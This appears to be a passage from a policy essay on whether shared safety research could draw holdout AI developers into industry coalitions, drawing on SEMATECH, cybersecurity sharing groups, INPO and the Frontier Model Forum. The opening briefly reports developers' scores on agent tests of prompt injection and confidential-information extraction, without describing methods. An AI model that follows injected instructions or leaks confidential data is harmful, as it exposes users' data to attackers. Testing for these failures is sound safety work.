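Some holdouts may want to use more safety research but be unable to. The best evidence for this comes from another set of tests in the index, on AI agents, which are systems that operate software to carry out tasks for a user. The Center for AI Safety collects these tests, which include prompt injections and attempts to make an agent reveal confidential information. Lower scores are better. OpenAI scored 41.5 and Anthropic 44.5, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored about 90.

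Failures of this kind let attackers steal paying customers' data, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent them. The weaker developers still do much worse here than on plainly harmful requests, which suggests that they don't know how to do better or can't spare the engineers. However, the tests also cover deliberate misuse by users, so the scores don't measure attacks on customers alone.

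This would be the more hopeful explanation for a coalition, which could offer such developers the help of its experienced staff.

Other evidence suggests that some developers lack the motive to use free safety research, not the ability. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time but no scarce technical skill, and five companies have put theirs online, where anyone can imitate them. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had not published one by June 2026, although all four had signed general commitments on safety. The three Chinese companies may see less need for one because their regulators set their own requirements.

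Marking text as AI-written mainly protects people who might otherwise be fooled by it. The Institute found no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba do mark their output, as a 2025 Chinese national standard requires, and the Chinese government has acted against companies that don't comply. The labels are fairly simple, so this is weak evidence about difficult methods, but in this case a legal duty led developers to adopt a safety measure when free knowledge had not.

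Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give reasons to expect the same elsewhere. They say drug companies rarely neglect safety, even though they compete hard, because regulators can refuse to approve a drug and patients can sue. They also describe companies that understood a danger and carried on, such as Meta, which they say kept addictive features in Instagram after its own research found that the app harmed teenagers' mental health. If a developer treats AI risks the same way, more research will help it understand those risks more precisely but won't make it act on them.

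Each explanation is probably right for some methods. Given Google's results, weak motives seem to explain the missing virology filters better than lack of skill does, but lack of skill may well explain much of the trouble with agents. A comparison of companies that differ in size, country and business model can't settle the question.

### A trial of help without conditions

A coalition could learn more by offering some holdouts technical help and asking for nothing in return. Since these developers already have the papers, the help would have to come from engineers who have implemented a method before. They would spend a few months implementing it at each holdout, which would remove most of *m* and leave *t* unchanged.

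There are too few frontier developers for a convincing comparison between those that got help and those that did not. Comparing methods within each company would be better. The organisers could choose eight published methods that the developer doesn't use, pick four at random, and offer engineers to help with those. For the other four, the developer would get only the papers and code. Six months after the engineers left, an independent evaluator would check which of the eight methods were in use.

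| Methods still running after six months | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mostly those that came with help | The developer lacked know-how |
| Few or none of the eight | The methods were not worth their safety tax to the developer |
| Most of all eight | Attention or publicity was enough, or the developer would have adopted them anyway |

A check on whether a company still uses the filter has to come well after the engineers leave, because the company might accept free help out of politeness and then switch the filter off when customers first complain.

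The organisers could also pay the running costs of two of the four methods that came with help. If the developer kept those two and dropped the other two, the tax would be the main obstacle, and the coalition would gain more from making its existing methods cheaper than from producing new ones. Anthropic's experience with filters suggests that a year of such work can reduce costs a lot.

A refusal would be harder to interpret. The developer might have no interest in safety, or it might not want a competitor's engineers looking at its models. Using staff from an independent evaluator would reduce that worry but probably not remove it. The trial would also tend to attract developers that already wanted to improve, so a good result would be weak evidence about the most careless ones.

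The trial would work only if the help were unconditional. If a developer had to accept safety commitments first, it might refuse because it disliked the commitments, and nobody would learn whether it wanted the research. The coalition would be giving away help it might otherwise have traded, but that help would cover only a handful of methods that are already public.

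## Whether shared research has brought firms into a coalition

Giving a holdout free help would show whether it wants safety research, but not whether it would accept commitments to get more. The best evidence on that comes from coalitions that have already offered their members shared knowledge. A firm's decision to join one is evidence only if the firm would have stayed out without that knowledge. This is hard to establish because firms also join coalitions to look responsible, to influence rules, or to persuade a government not to regulate.

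### Public findings with private by-products

In the 1980s the economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed a theory of joint products, which are public and private benefits that come from the same activity. A research programme can publish all its findings and still give participants benefits that readers don't get. Participants may see results early, work alongside other companies' staff, help choose what to study, and pay less for research they would otherwise have done alone.

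In the usual model of a public good, a firm contributes less when others contribute more. Cornes and Sandler showed that joint products, where a contribution produces both a public good and a private benefit for the contributor, can reverse this if the private benefit becomes more valuable as the public good grows. For example, a seat on the committee that chooses research topics is worth more when the committee has a large budget.

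Suppose five companies run a programme that costs 25 and publishes its findings immediately. The findings are worth 30 to every developer, and each participant also gets private by-products worth 8. A sixth company gets the 30 whether or not it joins, so it compares the 8 with its share of the cost, about 4.2. It joins if it only has to pay that share. If membership also required safety commitments that cost it 20, it would join only if the by-products were worth more than 24.2.

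Even if many firms pay to join a research consortium, that does not show that its research would persuade any of them to delay a product. A coalition's requirements for its members therefore matter as much as the number of members.

### SEMATECH and the American chip industry

Fourteen American chip makers formed SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing sales to Japanese competitors. Members paid 1% of their chip sales in dues, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year.

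SEMATECH's founders had planned to develop production methods together, but members were reluctant to reveal their own methods to competitors, so SEMATECH moved most of its effort to helping the makers of chip-making equipment. In the early years, members could buy the improved machines about a year before outsiders. Outsiders complained, and SEMATECH later relaxed the rule. The equipment makers also wanted to sell to everyone, which meant that much of the benefit would have reached non-members anyway.

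Cypress Semiconductor stayed out, and its chief executive, T. J. Rodgers, argued that the consortium mainly served large companies. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris left soon afterwards. The change of agenda seems to have been one reason they left, since it offered less to companies that had joined to learn about production methods.

In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%. They thought this was most likely because members had stopped duplicating each other's work. Members were not a random sample of the industry, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

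If the estimate is right, dividing the cost of research saved companies a substantial amount, but those companies were already spending heavily on research. An AI developer that does almost no safety research would save little by sharing it. A safety coalition might also be disappointed if its members responded to pooling by spending less, unless the remaining research accomplished more.

SEMATECH is good evidence that competitors will pay for joint research, even when much of it reaches outsiders. It provides little evidence about whether they would accept restrictions on their products, because members mainly had to pay dues and lend staff. The government subsidy also makes it hard to tell how many companies would have joined for the research alone.

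### Free-riding inside cybersecurity groups

Companies in many American industries exchange warnings about computer attacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The federal government encouraged industries to set these up in 1998, and financial companies had one by 1999. Members get alerts and can ask each other about attacks in confidence. Outsiders still get security updates from software makers and public warnings from government agencies, though often later and with less detail.

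A member can also free-ride by reading everyone else's warnings and not reporting attacks on itself. In a 2003 model, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found that sharing information lets each company reach a given level of security for less money. But without a further incentive, each company does better by withholding its own information and using what the others provide, and the companies then spend too little on security.

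Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in a 2005 model that included competition for customers. In their model, sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable to larger companies and to companies whose products are close substitutes. Frontier AI developers fit both conditions quite well.

Gordon and colleagues expect companies to spend less on security when they share security information, but Gal-Or and Ghose expect them to spend more. Their predictions differ because their models make different assumptions, and neither paper measures what real companies did. Both papers also examine how much firms share, not whether a reluctant firm would accept outside rules to get access to what others share.

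An AI safety coalition could have the problem Gordon and colleagues describe even after recruiting a holdout. Other members can check whether the new member has run a required test, but they can't easily tell whether it has found a flaw and kept quiet. A developer that joined mainly to read other companies' warnings would contribute few of its own. The coalition could refuse to send warnings to members that never contribute any, but this would penalise a careful company that had found fewer flaws.

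### Nuclear operators and outside pressure

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) asks much more of its members. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs. Teams that include experienced staff from other operators inspect each plant, grade it and report confidentially to its management. The plant gets advice from people who have run similar reactors, and much of that advice would be hard to put in a manual.

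INPO's reviews closely resemble the help that an AI safety coalition might offer, and the company is expected to fix what the reviewers find. But several other pressures kept companies in INPO. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees described an industry whose members believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant, and the industry's own insurer required INPO membership and took its grades into account.

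The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the company's leadership much harder, and senior executives left.

Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members, and nobody can separate the effect of the reviews from that of outside pressure. The reviews alone seem unlikely to have brought in the least careful operators. Those operators had the most to learn, but at Peach Bottom even a member didn't act on the advice until the regulator intervened. INPO's experience suggests that confidential help can make outside pressure more useful, because a company that has to improve also gets expert advice on how to do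 it.

### How the Frontier Model Forum gained members

In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, their joint announcement of July 2023, the founders of the Forum promised to benefit the entire AI ecosystem. They did not present the Forum's research as a private reward.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to its *Updates*. They are the only later members, so they are the best test of whether shared knowledge attracts companies to the Forum. In the Forum's announcement, Nick Clegg of Meta spoke of sharing best practices to keep the company's products and models safe, and David Zapolsky of Amazon spoke of advancing the science, standards and best practices of AI safety.

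These statements fit the idea that shared knowledge was an attraction, but a company that joined for its reputation would probably have said the same. The timing suggests other motives as well, because joining an industry safety group just before a summit is good publicity. The day after they joined, Amazon and Meta were among 16 companies that signed a set of safety commitments at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul.

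Amazon and Meta also joined about ten months before the Forum announced its confidential information-sharing agreement. They may have expected something like it, since the announcement said information-sharing was central to the Forum's work and that members already shared lessons. But they couldn't have known how useful the formal exchange would be.

The Forum doesn't seem to have grown in the 15 months after it announced its most exclusive benefit. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in June, the Forum's executive director named the same six members and said all of them were party to the agreement. This is only weak evidence that the benefit doesn't attract companies, because so few could have joined.

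The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements make it a poor test of whether research can change a company's behaviour. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier AI, publish guidelines for managing them, and support safety research. It must also show that it reviews its models' safety and that these reviews may lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

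A company has to meet most of these requirements before it gets any of the private information. The Forum therefore selects companies that already take some precautions, and comparing members with outsiders would make the Forum look more effective than it is. The requirements could still change a company that wanted to join but, for example, had not yet published its guidelines. As far as is known, neither Amazon nor Meta has said publicly that it adopted a safety measure to qualify.

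Some developers of the leading open-weight models would probably meet the capability requirement. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, and the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. However, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had not published safety frameworks by June 2026, and American restrictions on technology might make it difficult to admit a Chinese company.

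Outsiders get much of the Frontier Model Forum's work without joining. The Forum has published a framework on jailbreaks and is inviting comments from outside experts until 21 December 2026. For tests of whether models could help make biological weapons, its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a system with three levels, in which some information goes to the public, some goes only to trusted networks of experts, and some stays private.

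This is close to what Cornes and Sandler described, since one set of tests produces both public and private information. But the three levels depend on how dangerous the information is, so the Forum has little freedom to move a result from the public level to the private one just to make membership more attractive.

Members also fund the Forum through their fees and control it through an operating board made up of their representatives. A company that wants to influence what the industry regards as good practice may value a place on that board more than early access to a paper. A company that disagrees with the other members may also value a place, as a way to limit their influence.

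### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is closer to ordinary pooled research than the confidential exchange is. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic funders set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the fund's purpose as supporting technical research that improves safety and allows independent, standardised tests of frontier models.

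The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund since then. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, reports that the second group of projects came from more than 100 proposals. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

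The grants support independent researchers, who usually want to publish, so a developer outside the Forum can expect to read most of the results. The funders can still influence which subjects the fund supports, and they may hear about promising work and researchers before others do.

Sharing the cost is probably not an important benefit here. If the fund held $10 million and the philanthropists had paid nothing, an equal share would have been $2.5 million for each founder. Any of the founders could easily pay for the whole fund alone if it wanted the research.

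The Forum names its founders as the companies that supported the fund, and does not mention Amazon or Meta. The fund therefore looks like something the founders were willing to provide for everyone, as Olson would expect of companies that gain a lot from a public good. Nothing suggests that it attracted Amazon or Meta, which joined later and could have read the results of the funded research without joining.

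### What SpaceX joined instead

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI, now called SpaceXAI, as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026. The company has published a risk framework, but it may do too little safety research to meet the other entry requirements.

Its parent company, SpaceX, has been willing to join other groups. In July 2026 it became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia organised to build security tools and share them openly. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists the 37 founders, which range from chip designers to a bank and do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

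The Open Secure AI Alliance makes its tools available to everyone, so early access can't be the main reason to join. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reports that Nvidia will contribute models, data and software for AI agents. Hugging Face will contribute a safe format for storing model weights, and SpaceXAI is among the companies offering open-source AI technology.

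Members appear to get mostly commercial and political benefits in return. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia sells chips to companies that run such models, and several other members build products with them. These firms benefit if governments don't restrict open models, and a useful set of free security tools helps them argue against restrictions.

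SpaceX also signed the White House's AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met six of the companies that had signed it on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

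| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Founder of the Open Secure AI Alliance | At the December meeting of accord signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes |

SpaceX and Nvidia both stayed out of the Forum, which shares safety information privately among its members, but they joined a group that gives its tools away and signed commitments that the government wanted. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so it may have less use for the Forum's information. SpaceX's choices suggest that a request from the White House can be a stronger incentive than access to competitors' safety knowledge. The accord may also have been easier to accept because none of the milestones announced in December requires a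 company to delay a model.

The European developer Mistral was one of ten AI companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories agreed to allow some independent testing, provide early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed.

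Mistral had scored lowest in the Future of Life Institute's index a few months earlier, so it is the kind of developer a safety coalition would want to recruit. It is also French, and France was one of the six governments that backed the declaration. Mistral's signature shows that a reluctant developer will make public promises without a research pool as a reward, but not that it will keep them. BetaKit notes that nobody yet knows how the commitments will be enforced.

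### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026 the three leading American developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning another body, which might have stronger powers than the Forum. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had been discussing it before Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

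Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the group's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. As far as is known, they had not launched it by early December.

Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies based the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the new body would have.

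*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese article that relays The Information's reporting, gives more detail about the plan. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

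The terms of membership were also undecided. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-model developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to entry and leave competitors, especially open-model developers, without a say in the standards.

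None of the reported functions is mainly about sharing research. If members exchanged full incident reports and published only summaries, they might have valuable information that outsiders lack, but nobody has said whether they would do this. The planners seem to expect companies to take part for other reasons.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, mentioned one of these reasons when he proposed a similar body in July 2026. He expected developers to want the "frontier" label because being tested would show that their models mattered. Under his plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Later, they might have to pass the tests to release a model in the United States. Elon Musk called the framework thoughtful and a good starting point.

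Prestige may attract a developer that wants customers to see it as a leader, but it would matter less to a company that everyone already regards as one. Possible exclusion from the American market would be a much stronger incentive. Exclusion resembles the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club more than it resembles a share in joint research, and a government would have to impose it.

### Which by-products could move a holdout

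Sharing costs mainly appeals to companies that would otherwise pay for the research themselves, because it saves them money, as SEMATECH's members apparently found. A holdout that was not planning to do the research would take on a new expense by joining, even at a discount.

Early access appeals to more companies, because even one with no research programme may want a warning about an attack on its models. But nothing in the Forum's record suggests that any company has joined because of such warnings.

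Staff exchange is more promising for a holdout that lacks know-how. INPO's visiting reviewers are the closest precedent, and SEMATECH relied heavily on staff lent by its members. An exchange would also let the holdout's engineers learn which of their problems other companies have already solved.

Influence over standards could persuade even a developer with little interest in safety to join, provided it expects the standards to affect it. Suppose a developer outside the coalition thinks rules drafted by its competitors would cost it 40, while rules it had helped to draft would cost it 25. If it sees a 60% chance of the rules becoming binding, helping to draft them is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9. That is less than the cost of joining in the earlier example, which was 30. But a six-month lead on research was worth 25 to a developer that would use all of it, and the two benefits together, worth 34, would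 be enough for the developer to join.

The value of the seat depends on how likely the holdout thinks binding rules are. If it sees only a 10% chance, the seat is worth 1.5 and the holdout does not join. The offer could therefore become less attractive when legislation stalls, even if the coalition's research is as good as before.

A developer that joins for influence may use it to weaken the standards. The 15 it expects to save in the example could come from removing a badly designed requirement, or one that would have prevented an accident. Existing members could limit the damage by settling the main commitments before they admit the developer and letting it vote only on how to carry them out. But a vote is worth less to a holdout when more has been settled in advance.
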